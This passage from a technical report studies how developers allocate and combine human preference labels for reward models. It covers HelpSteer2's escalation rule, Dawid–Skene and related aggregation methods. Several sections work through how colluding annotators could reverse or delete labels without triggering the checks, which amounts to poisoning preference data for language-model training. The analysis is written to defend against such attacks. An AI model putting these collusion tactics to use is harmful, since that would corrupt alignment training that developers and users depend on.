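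4. The remaining tasks go on to a round aimed at the next level of difficulty, with at least twice as many new labels each.
5. In the last round the threshold is zero, so every remaining task gets whichever label is ahead.

Let m be the number of tasks. To reach an average error rate of ε, the best adaptive schemes need a total number of labels proportional to

(m / λσ²) · log(1/ε),

where λ is now the harmonic mean over all tasks, found by averaging the values of 1/λ and inverting the result. For schemes that fix the assignment in advance, the budget is proportional to

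(m / λ_min σ²) · log(1/ε),

where λ_min belongs to the hardest tasks. Without adaptation, the requester doesn't know which tasks are hard and has to give every task as many labels as the hardest ones need. Adaptation saves a factor of λ/λ_min.

Khetan and Oh tested this in a simulation with 1,800 tasks, in which 30% of workers were reliable and the rest answered at random. A third of the tasks had a λ of 1, a third 1/4 and a third 1/16. The values of 1/λ are 1, 4 and 16, which average 7, so the harmonic mean of λ is 1/7, and the non-adaptive method was predicted to need 16/7, or about 2.3, times as many labels as the adaptive one. In the simulation, it needed twice as many to reach an error rate of 0.2%, with 360 labels per task against 180. When three quarters of the tasks were in the easiest group, the predicted ratio rose to almost 5, and the simulation roughly matched it.

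The ratio between the budgets is more useful than their size, because the simulated crowd was poor, the target error rate was strict, and the proofs apply to very large collections of tasks. No developer would buy 180 labels per comparison. The method also needs information that a developer may not have, such as the quality of the crowd and the distribution of difficulty. The proof assumes that the requester always knows the average difficulty of the remaining tasks, which the simulated version had to estimate.

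The larger problem for defending influential comparisons is that an allocation proportional to 1/λ assigns labels by difficulty rather than influence. The hardest third of the simulated tasks gets about three quarters of the labels (16 of every 21), though some of those tasks may have almost no effect on the trained model. Easy, influential comparisons get the fewest labels, even though a few honest votes on them would outvote a dishonest one.

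### Adding influence

Influence can be added to this theory with a short derivation, which is original here and not a published result. Suppose a comparison has influence w, difficulty λ and r labels. Assume that the chance of a wrong final label is exp(−cλr), where c depends on the quality of the crowd. If the developer has a fixed total of R labels, the aim is to

minimise Σ w·exp(−cλr), subject to Σ r = R.

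One more label on a comparison reduces its expected harm by about wcλ·exp(−cλr). If this reduction were larger on one comparison than on another, the developer could do better by moving a label. At the optimum it therefore has the same value, μ, on every comparison that gets any labels, and μ acts as the price of a label. Setting the reduction equal to μ and solving for r gives

r = ln(wcλ/μ) / (cλ),

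or zero if that is negative. When every w is 1, this matches the allocation that Khetan and Oh give for tasks of known difficulty.

Influence appears only inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by 100 adds ln(100)/(cλ) labels, whatever the starting number. Hoeffding's bound, a standard upper limit on the error of a majority vote, gives c = ½ when every annotator reports faithfully. Manino and colleagues use the same bound. With c = ½, a hundredfold increase in influence adds about 11 labels at q = 0.95 and 37 at q = 0.75.

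The bound is very loose when there are few votes. With three votes at q = 0.95, it gives a maximum error rate of 30%, while the true rate is 0.7%. The table therefore gives the formula's answer followed by the exact optimum for a majority vote in brackets, at a price of μ = 0.05. At that price, avoiding a wrong label on a comparison of influence 1 is worth buying 20 labels. The exact figures assume an odd number of votes, and all entries are rounded to whole labels.

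| Honest annotators who prefer the better response | Influence 1 | Influence 10 | Influence 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 (1) | 11 (3) | 17 (5) |
| 75% | 7 (1) | 26 (13) | 44 (25) |
| 65% | 0 (1) | 49 (21) | 100 (59) |
| 55% | 0 (1) | 0 (13) | 461 (205) |

On an easy comparison, a hundredfold increase in influence justifies going from one annotator to five. That is affordable if the list of influential comparisons is short. The developer also doesn't need precise estimates of influence, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the exact answer by only two labels in the top row.

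Harder comparisons warrant more labels only up to a point. In the column for influence 10, the exact number rises from 3 to 21, then falls to 13 at 55% and 1 at 52%. Each vote on such a close comparison gives so little information about the majority view that extra labels aren't worth their cost. The formula exaggerates this drop by cutting off all labels too early, but the exact calculation also rises and then falls.

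Both methods call for hundreds of labels on very influential near-ties, so a developer would need to cap the number and use discussion or an expert instead. The calculation may overstate how many labels are needed, since it treats choosing the less popular response as equally harmful whether honest annotators split 55–45 or 95–5.

Asking annotators one at a time makes it cheaper to protect against errors. Li and colleagues note that their rule can give errors different weights, and multiplying the penalty for an error by w has the same effect as dividing the price of a label by w. Once the remaining chance of error is smaller than the price of a label divided by w, another label can't reduce the expected penalty enough to justify its price. With a price of 0.05, the developer should stop at 95% confidence at the latest for a comparison with influence 1, and at 99.95% for one with influence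 100.

If 95% of honest annotators agree, a lead of three votes gives more than 99.95% confidence and takes 3.3 labels on average, compared with 5 in the fixed vote. If 75% agree, the same confidence requires a lead of seven votes and about 14 labels on average, compared with 25. These averages assume that the developer knows the level of agreement. A developer who doesn't know it can use the rule of Abraham and colleagues and demand a lower error rate on influential comparisons, which again increases the number of labels only logarithmically.

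*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that selects existing labels for verification according to how much correcting them could change a final score. It stops when the score is known precisely enough. To decide when to stop, it uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks them. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, an auditor who recalculates it after every label and uses the results to decide when to stop will be wrong more than 5% of the time. In the experiments, the method typically needed substantially fewer checks than other methods with the same guarantee.

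In *Adaptive Deep Learning from Crowds*, Yang, Li and Pedrycz train an image classifier while labels are still arriving and use it to choose which worker labels which image. For each worker, the software shortlists the images for which it is least certain of that worker's answer, then picks one that helps balance the categories covered so far. On two image datasets, this reduced the number of labels without reducing accuracy. An image can get extra labels because the model is uncertain, even if no two workers have disagreed about it. Because the software matches workers to images, the method loses the protection of random assignment.

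### Independent errors

All these allocation rules are based on models in which annotators make errors independently and don't collude. When honest annotators make the same mistake, a stopping rule will soon assign high confidence to the wrong response.

Collusion has a similar effect, though random assignment limits the damage. Suppose 95% of honest annotators prefer the better response, but 10% of the workforce has agreed to vote for the other one. A randomly drawn annotator then votes correctly 85.5% of the time. A developer who doesn't know about the colluders and stops collecting votes once one response leads by three will expect an error rate of about 0.015%. The true rate on the targeted comparisons is about 0.5%, or about 33 times as high.

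The developer can plan for this by assuming the lower accuracy. Keeping the error rate below 0.05% then requires a lead of five instead of three and about 7 labels on average instead of 3.3. This works only if colluders are also rare among the people qualified to judge the topic.

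## The two-stage annotation rule used for HelpSteer2

NVIDIA applied an escalation rule to real preference data when it built HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report that about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, along with four other qualities such as correctness. They also compared the two responses directly, but NVIDIA didn't publish those answers at first. As *HelpSteer2* explains, NVIDIA formed preference pairs from the ratings by treating the response with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one. The rule had four steps:

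1. Three annotators rate each response.
2. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators rate it.
3. NVIDIA keeps the three ratings that agree most and averages them.
4. If the three kept ratings for either response still differ by more than 2 points, NVIDIA drops the prompt and both responses.

Conference slides by Wang and colleagues give examples of the last two steps. The mean of five ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 is 0.8, but the mean of the three closest ratings is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 4 are too far apart, so the sample is discarded.

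The average sample had 3.41 annotators. Each escalation adds two annotators, so about a fifth of samples (0.41/2) were escalated. Step 4 removed about 10% of samples, and NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations. Keeping three ratings out of 3.41 on 90% of the samples would exclude only about 21% of annotations, which suggests that most exclusions came from other quality checks.

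### Why agreement rose

NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which compares the gaps between annotators' ratings with the gaps expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 in the first annotations to 0.706 after improvements to the process, and to 0.791 after step 4.

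Besides adding annotators, NVIDIA clarified the guidelines on edge cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. The contractor had at least two people review each annotation, and removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. The paper attributes the rise to 0.706 to these measures together with step 3, while the slides attribute it to the clearer guidelines alone. Neither reports the effect of the extra annotators separately.

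Discarding samples on which annotators disagree also raises kappa without making anyone more accurate. Suppose three people choose ratings from 0 to 4 at random, so kappa is 0. Dropping every sample whose ratings differ by more than 2 points leaves 52% of the samples. Kappa among these is 0.50, because the average squared gap between two ratings is 1.54, half the 3.08 expected by chance from the remaining ratings.

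Something similar happened with real annotations, where filtering raised kappa without changing any answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later released the annotators' direct comparisons, which used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Kappa for the raw answers was 0.489. Keeping the three closest answers and dropping samples where those differed by more than 2 raised it to 0.843. Then excluding the 22% of samples whose rounded average was zero raised it to 0.878.

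Models trained on HelpSteer2 performed well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better response higher. The same base model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But NVIDIA had also changed the prompts, responses and guidelines, so the 23-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of using several annotators.

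### Disagreement as the trigger

NVIDIA adds annotators when the first three disagree, which is a sign that a comparison is difficult rather than influential. If the three ratings are similar, no more annotators are added, even if the comparison is one of only two in the dataset about drug doses.

Much of the disagreement is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined HelpSteer2's individual annotations, including those from samples that NVIDIA had dropped. Annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of the pairs. In a hand-checked sample of these, verbosity played a part in 44%, formatting in 32%, and factual or other errors in only 24%, with some pairs in several categories. In one pair, on how Chongqing hot pot differs from Chengdu hot pot, one response used a numbered list and the other used headings. A developer who pays for two more annotations of that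 pair mostly learns about formatting preferences, which thousands of other comparisons also cover.

The rule still gives every comparison at least three annotators, more than most preference data gets. A developer with an influence ranking could instead assign more annotators to high-influence comparisons and fewer to the rest.

### Rules for other preference datasets

MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, collects four labels for every comparison. According to *ResponseRank*, two come from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field, all drawn from a pool of 227 annotators, and a majority vote decides. Four labels per comparison is 17% more than HelpSteer2's average of 3.41. An even number of votes also allows ties, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons.

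The fixed panel has an advantage against collusion. Colluders can't change how many annotators anyone using it has to pay, and if they have joined only the crowdworker pool, they can hold at most two of the four votes.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends NVIDIA's approach to 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators from a pool of more than 6,400 across 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA again kept the three closest answers and dropped comparisons where those three differed by more than 2. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found that models improved steadily as their training budget for HelpSteer3 data grew, while training on preferences inferred from Reddit scores left models worse than no training. It attributes part of the difference to HelpSteer3's instructed annotators and explicit guidelines, but did not test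 the number of annotators separately.

A lower threshold for escalation requires more annotations. *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigned two annotators to each of the 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips in its dataset and added a third whenever the two disagreed. Each pair had 2.49 annotators on average, so about half the pairs needed a third.

*CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) collected preferences on 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. Five AI judges voted on each pair before any person labelled it, and their level of agreement set the number of annotators. If all five agreed, two people labelled the pair. If four agreed, or three agreed and the other two split, four people labelled it. Six people labelled pairs with closer votes. Another person reviewed the pair if the assigned annotators disagreed, and the human majority set the final label.

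Colluders cannot affect the first stage of this process, which is an improvement on HelpSteer2. But they may be able to predict its result, because anyone can put the same question to publicly available models. The pairs on which the models agree get the fewest people, so a colluder assigned such a pair knows there is probably only one other annotator. Like NVIDIA's rule, this one assigns people according to a pair's difficulty rather than its influence.

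### If one annotator in ten colludes

To analyze how NVIDIA's rule would work under a hypothetical attack, suppose that 10% of annotators collude and that every panel is drawn at random from a large workforce.

On 0.1% of panels, all three annotators are colluders, and their matching ratings cause no escalation. Another 27% of panels have both colluders and honest annotators. If the colluders on all of these mixed panels gave ratings far from the honest ones, they could force up to 0.54 extra labels per sample (0.27 × 2). If all-honest panels escalated at the usual rate, the average would rise 13%, from 3.41 annotators to about 3.84. The actual average would be lower, because no rating is more than 2 points from an honest rating of 2.

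Colluders who force escalation waste the developer's money, but they also bring in additional honest annotators, so colluders who want to change the result would do better to stay within the 2-point limit. Suppose two honest annotators both give response A a 3 and response B a 2, and the third annotator, a colluder, gives A a 1 and B a 4. The ratings for each response differ by exactly 2 points, so NVIDIA adds no annotators. A's average is 2.33 and B's is 2.67. Rounded to whole numbers, B wins 3 to 2.

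A single colluder therefore reverses the preference of two honest annotators without triggering any check. At least one colluder is on 27% of panels, but colluders are a majority on only 2.8%. On comparisons like this one, averaging ratings therefore gives them almost ten times as many chances to reverse the result as a majority vote would. The reversal works only if the honest ratings of the two responses are close and leave room to move at both ends of the scale. If the honest ratings are 4 and 3, a lone colluder can produce a tie but not a reversal.

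The direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference are harder to reverse. If two honest annotators both answer 1, a colluder who answers −1 brings the rounded average to zero, which removes the comparison from training. An answer of −3 is too far from the others and triggers the disagreement filter.

When a sample reaches five annotators, keeping the three ratings closest to each other usually protects it from a single colluder, whose rating is the outlier. Two colluders are more dangerous because they can agree beforehand to give identical ratings. The table shows the rounded final score in three cases.

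| Honest ratings | Colluders' ratings | Ratings kept | Final score | Honest average, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 3 |

The colluders win if the honest rating nearest to theirs is closer than the honest ratings are to one another. In the last two rows, NVIDIA would discard two honest ratings as outliers. The median of all five ratings would be less extreme, at 2 in the second row and 1 in the third, because two colluders can't move it outside the range of the honest ratings.

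So this step works well on easy responses and badly on contested ones. If the honest annotators all give the same rating, colluders need three of the five places to change the score, and they hold at least three on 0.86% of panels. If the honest ratings are spread out, two places can be enough, and colluders hold at least two on 8.1% of panels. That is worse than the 2.8% for a majority vote of three, even though the developer has paid for two more labels.

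Step 4 doesn't help here either, at least if NVIDIA chooses the three closest ratings by helpfulness alone. Among any five ratings from 0 to 4, either three are at least 2 or three are at most 1, so three of them always lie within 2 points of each other. The rule can drop a response only if it has fewer than five ratings, for instance because a reviewer removed some.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, a lone colluder could also get a comparison removed, because NVIDIA dropped any comparison for which even one annotator answered that neither response was valid. With three annotators per comparison, colluders could remove 27% of the comparisons they targeted, and with five, 41%. When few comparisons cover a topic, removing the honest ones could matter as much as flipping a label. Requiring consensus gives each annotator similar power, and can eliminate a lot of data even without collusion. *MER 2026*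 (2026), a competition on recognising emotions in video, asked three annotators about each of 1,000 test samples and kept the 380 on which they reached a consensus.

Outsiders would struggle to find any of this in the published data. *Whose Gold?* notes that NVIDIA originally released HelpSteer2 as combined scores without annotator identities. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA published individual preferences from up to three annotators per comparison, although as many as five had labelled it. A developer should keep the discarded answers and a record of who gave each one, because they could show a pair of colluders repeatedly outvoting honest people.

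For influential comparisons, the developer could also record which response each annotator rated higher, take a majority vote, and add annotators whenever anyone disagrees. In the example of the lone colluder, A would win by two votes to one, and the developer would add two more annotators because of the disagreement. Based on SpeechJudge, this rule might require more annotators for half of an ordinary dataset, but the cost is manageable if the developer applies it only to a short list of comparisons.

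## Combining the votes: majority, weighted majority and Dawid–Skene

Once several annotators have labelled an influential comparison, the developer has to combine their labels into something a reward model can train on. The simplest method is a majority vote, which requires no information about the annotators. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a majority vote treats annotators as equally reliable and independent of one another. When both conditions hold, the error rate falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%.

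Calling a vote "right" assumes that one response really is better, which is doubtful for many preferences. The standard methods rely on that assumption, so it is easiest to explain them before questioning it.

### A weight for each annotator

Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (32.4%), if the best annotator and exactly one of the others are right (43.2%), or if only the two weaker ones are right (3.6%). That adds up to 79.2%. The developer would do better to use only the best annotator's answer, which is right 90% of the time.

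A weighted vote can do this automatically. Assume that each response is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes, that annotators err independently, and that each has a known accuracy p. If response A is better, an annotator votes for it with probability p. If response B is better, the same annotator votes for A with probability 1 − p. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts a weight of

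ln(p / (1 − p)).

The response with the larger total is more likely to be the better one. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013).

An accuracy of 90% gives a weight of 2.20, and an accuracy of 60% gives 0.41. The weights of the two weaker annotators total only 0.81, so they can't outvote the best one, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Their votes still affect the developer's confidence, which is 95% if all three agree and 80% if the two weaker annotators disagree with the best one. A plain majority would need about 40 annotators with 60% accuracy to reach 90%.

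The logarithm matters here because with weights proportional to p, the two weaker annotators would still win, 1.2 to 0.9. With log-odds weights, an annotator who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other response.

In practice the developer has to estimate p. One way is to include some comparisons with trusted labels, meaning labels from a source the developer has independent reason to believe, such as an in-house expert. If an annotator gets k of m such comparisons right, the obvious estimate is k/m, but this gives an infinite weight to anyone with a perfect record, even on three questions. Berend and Kontorovich derive a better rule. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the best weight is

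ln((k + 1) / (m − k + 1)),

which amounts to adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. A perfect record then earns a weight of 1.39 after three questions and 3.43 after thirty. In one of their simulations, with five experts whose accuracies were drawn at random, this rule did best at every sample size. The uncorrected log-odds rule needed about 60 test answers per expert to beat even a crude weight of k/m − ½.

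### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Most preference comparisons have no trusted label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with medical records. They wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes but did not have the patients' true answers, so they estimated the true answers and the error rates together.

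The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each comparison i has a latent truth Tᵢ, a correct label that nobody observes. The share of comparisons whose truth is t is π(t). Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that j answers k when the truth is t. The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the truth is known, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's.

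A confusion matrix can describe biases that a single accuracy would hide. Suppose annotators label which of two responses is better, and one annotator leans towards whichever is shown first. This person might be right 95% of the time when the first response is better but only 70% when the second is. Their vote for the first response then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, while their vote for the second multiplies its odds by 0.70/0.05, or 14. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, write Dawid–Skene as a weighted vote in which the weight depends on the answer as well as the person. If an annotator is equally accurate in both cases, the weight is again ln(p/(1 − p)).

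Let yᵢⱼ be annotator j's vote on comparison i. The probability of all the votes on that comparison is

P(votes on i) = Σₜ π(t) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ),

where the product covers only the annotators who labelled it. The developer wants the values of π and C that make the whole set of votes most probable. This is circular, because counting someone's errors requires the truths, and inferring the truths requires the error rates. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts with a guess, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps.

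The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate the probability of each possible truth:

γᵢ(t) = π(t) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ) / Σₛ π(s) · Πⱼ Cⱼ(s, yᵢⱼ).

The maximisation step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates and the shares:

Cⱼ(t, k) = Σᵢ γᵢ(t) · [yᵢⱼ = k] / Σᵢ γᵢ(t),

π(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ γᵢ(t).

The bracket is 1 if j answered k and 0 otherwise, the sums for Cⱼ run over the comparisons that j labelled, and N is the total number of comparisons. No round can make the observed votes less probable, so the procedure converges, though not always to the best overall solution. It now runs quickly, although Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". In results that Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce, it processed 19,033 items in about three seconds.

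### One round by hand

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same five comparisons. Ana and Ben always agree, and Cleo dissents twice.

| Comparison | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |

We can simplify the arithmetic by giving each annotator a single accuracy instead of a full matrix and by assuming that A and B are equally likely beforehand.

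1. The majority supplies provisional truths. Ana and Ben match all five, and Cleo matches three.
2. In the maximisation step, adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one gives accuracies of 6/7, 6/7 and 4/7. The weights are ln 6 = 1.79 for Ana and Ben, and ln(4/3) = 0.29 for Cleo.
3. In the expectation step, the odds for the majority answer are 6 × 6 × 4/3 = 48 to 1 on the three unanimous comparisons, a probability of 98%. On the two contested ones they are 6 × 6 ÷ 4/3 = 27 to 1, or 96%.

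In the next maximisation step, Ana has 4.87 expected matches instead of 5, because the truths are no longer certain, and her weight falls to 1.64. After several more rounds, Ana's and Ben's weights settle at about 1.57, while Cleo's stays close to 0.29.

No label has changed, and the weights matter only when these people sit on other panels. If Ana later disagrees with Cleo and a third person who has Cleo's record, Ana's first-round weight is 1.79 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.58. The weighted vote chooses Ana's label, with a 77% probability that it is correct, while a plain majority would have chosen the other label.

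The 96% depends entirely on the assumptions. The votes would look the same if Ana had copied Ben's answers, or if Cleo were the only one reading the responses carefully.

### What the model needs

It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy at all. For each annotator let e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two independent annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that their agreement rate a satisfies

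2a − 1 = e₁e₂.

With two annotators there is one equation and two unknowns. An agreement rate of 58% fits accuracies of 90% and 60%, but it fits 70% and 70% equally well. A third annotator brings the number of equations to three, and then

e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃).

In the earlier panel, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the other two agree 52% of the time. The formula gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the best annotator's accuracy is 90%. Ibrahim and colleagues report that three annotators are also enough for the full Dawid–Skene model, provided that they label enough of the same items and their answers depend on the truth.

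The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean an accuracy of 10%. A panel with accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% produces the same agreement rates as the original panel. The votes can't distinguish the two panels, so the developer has to assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong.

The estimates also need a lot of data. The weaker pair's agreement rate of 52% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and the gap reaches two standard errors only with about 2,500 shared comparisons. Preference datasets rarely have that much overlap, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) relies instead on a known difference between the two models that wrote the responses.

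Adaptive redundancy makes the shortage worse, because comparisons that get only one label provide almost no information about anyone's reliability. If 500 influential comparisons get five labels each from a workforce of 200, each person supplies an average of 12.5 useful labels. An annotator with a true accuracy of 90% has a 28% chance of getting 12 out of 12 right, for a weight of 2.56, and an 11% chance of getting no more than 9 right, for a weight of 0.92 or less. Luck alone can therefore give equally good annotators weights that differ nearly threefold. A developer with so few labels per person should either use a plain majority or build up longer records first, for example by having several people label a random sample of ordinary comparisons. Random audits of comparisons that the model ranks low would supply some of these shared labels.

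Conditional independence is the hardest requirement to guarantee. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of annotators who make similar mistakes because they had similar training. People who coordinate their answers break the assumption on purpose. One remedy is a two-layer model that groups annotators whose answers are correlated, then treats each group's shared answer as a single noisy vote. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, methods that estimated the groups first were more accurate than those that ignored them.

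Where items do have right answers, Dawid–Skene usually beats a plain majority. Ibrahim and colleagues reproduce these error rates for three sets of labels from crowdworkers:

| Task | Items | Workers | Majority | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this document relevant to the search? | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Which species of blue bird is this? | 108 | 39 | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.3% |

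More elaborate methods don't always help. Karger and colleagues' aggregation algorithm was wrong on 39.8% of the sentence pairs, almost four times as often as majority vote.

### Difficulty, rankings and reward models

Dawid–Skene gives an annotator the same error rates on every comparison. Someone whose assignments include many near-ties will therefore look less reliable than an equally careful colleague with easier ones. GLAD, a 2009 model whose name stands for generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties, corrects for this by setting the chance of a correct answer to

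1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)),

where α is the annotator's ability and β is positive and larger for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1, so an error on a near-tie does little damage to their record. The price is one more unknown for every comparison, which is a lot to estimate from three or five votes. Random assignment removes part of the problem more cheaply, because over time everyone gets a similar mix of easy and hard comparisons.

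Crowd-BT, from 2013, adds annotator reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give its form as

P(annotator j prefers A) = q · σ(s) + (1 − q) · σ(−s),

where s is the score of A minus the score of B, σ is the logistic function, and q is the probability that j reports the preference the scores imply instead of reversing it. A q of 1 describes a faithful annotator, ½ someone who guesses, and 0 someone who always reverses the answer. Because the scores belong to items, two annotators needn't label the same comparison to be checked against each other, as long as their comparisons are linked through shared items. But Crowd-BT ranks a fixed collection, and in preference data most responses appear in only a few comparisons.

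Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by letting the language model in training supply the predictions. If it gives the chosen response a probability m of being better, and the annotator's reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

mη / (mη + (1 − m)(1 − η)).

Training uses this number as the label's weight, and each annotator's new reliability is the average weight of their labels. If an annotator's reliability is 80% and the model gave the chosen response a 95% chance, the label is 99% likely to be correct. If the model gave it only a 5% chance, the label is 17% likely to be correct, and training pushes mostly towards the response the annotator rejected. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions, the method raised win rates by up to 7 percentage points.

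RE-PO works with one label per comparison, but it is a weak substitute for collecting several labels on influential comparisons, because the model's predictions on thinly covered topics are often near 50%. When a prediction is exactly 50%, the formula returns η, the annotator's general reliability, so the model provides no check on the label. The guarantee that RE-PO recovers true reliabilities assumes that the model's predictions already match the true preferences.

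### Tests with preference data

In the most direct test of Dawid–Skene on preference data, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues applied their method, RGPO, to MultiPref and to 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They fitted Dawid–Skene with three possible truths (A is better, B is better, or a tie), dropped the comparisons classed as ties, and trained language models on the rest, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. Under their formula, the weight ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

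One of their training methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, as the share of contests won against an older GPT-4 model. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.9% |
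| Equal votes | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without labels that annotators marked as unsure | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 46.6% |

The full method gained 2.9 points over equal votes, or about 15 prompts out of 500, which Huang and colleagues report as statistically significant. Most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene labels. But removing the 4% of labels that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses did almost as well as Dawid–Skene alone, without modeling annotator reliability. The result varied between 44.3% and 46.6% when they changed a constant in the agreement weights. With a second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO lowered the DPO win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

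RGPO inferred more ties than equal voting did, 29% versus 12% on MultiPref and 32% versus 12% on HelpSteer2. Both methods drop ties, so RGPO's MultiPref training set was 19% smaller than the one from equal voting. Training time per pass fell by the same percentage, so the smaller dataset probably explains the faster training that the paper presents as a benefit of cleaner labels. Dropping near-ties may well help on average, but it hurts on topics with few comparisons.

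The average estimated reliability score on MultiPref was 0.65, where guessing among three answers would score 0.33. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attributed mainly to annotators having labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so each label's position in the list served as a stand-in, with all the labels in one position treated as one person's work. Reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions, but the differences may have little to do with the people who gave the ratings. NVIDIA collected fourth and fifth ratings only when the first three disagreed, so if the list follows the order of collection, later positions contain a higher proportion of contested responses. These scores therefore can't identify an unreliable individual, though they might still be useful for training.

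None of these experiments planted false labels, but Hosseini and colleagues did in work first released in January 2026 on simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. Their method gives each expert a trust value α and models the probability that the expert prefers A as σ(αs), where s is again the score difference. Training raises α for experts who agree with the learned scores. It moves α towards zero for those who guess, so the method ignores their labels, and below zero for those who consistently oppose the scores, so the method inverts their labels. The experts needn't label any of the same comparisons.

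With three honest experts and one who always preferred the worse movement, a simulated robot trained with signed trust succeeded at pushing an object into a hole about 85% of the time. It succeeded 100% of the time when trained on the true reward, and almost never when every expert had equal weight. On a walking task, replacing signed trust with Crowd-BT's reversal probability led to slower learning and a lower final score. An expert who consistently lied was often more useful than one who guessed, because the method could reverse the lies and learn from them.

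Reversing every score and every trust value fits the labels equally well, which is the same ambiguity as the square root above. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by starting all scores at zero and all experts at equal trust, so the larger group sets the direction. When an expert lied on a random quarter or half of the comparisons, the learned trust ended near zero or slightly positive, so the method would not invert the labels of someone who lies only occasionally.

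### When there is no single right answer

All of these models assume that when annotators disagree, at least one of them has made an error. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against this. It found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref comparisons, and that more than 75% of disagreements in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2 involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. For example, one MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and an annotator could prefer either without being mistaken.

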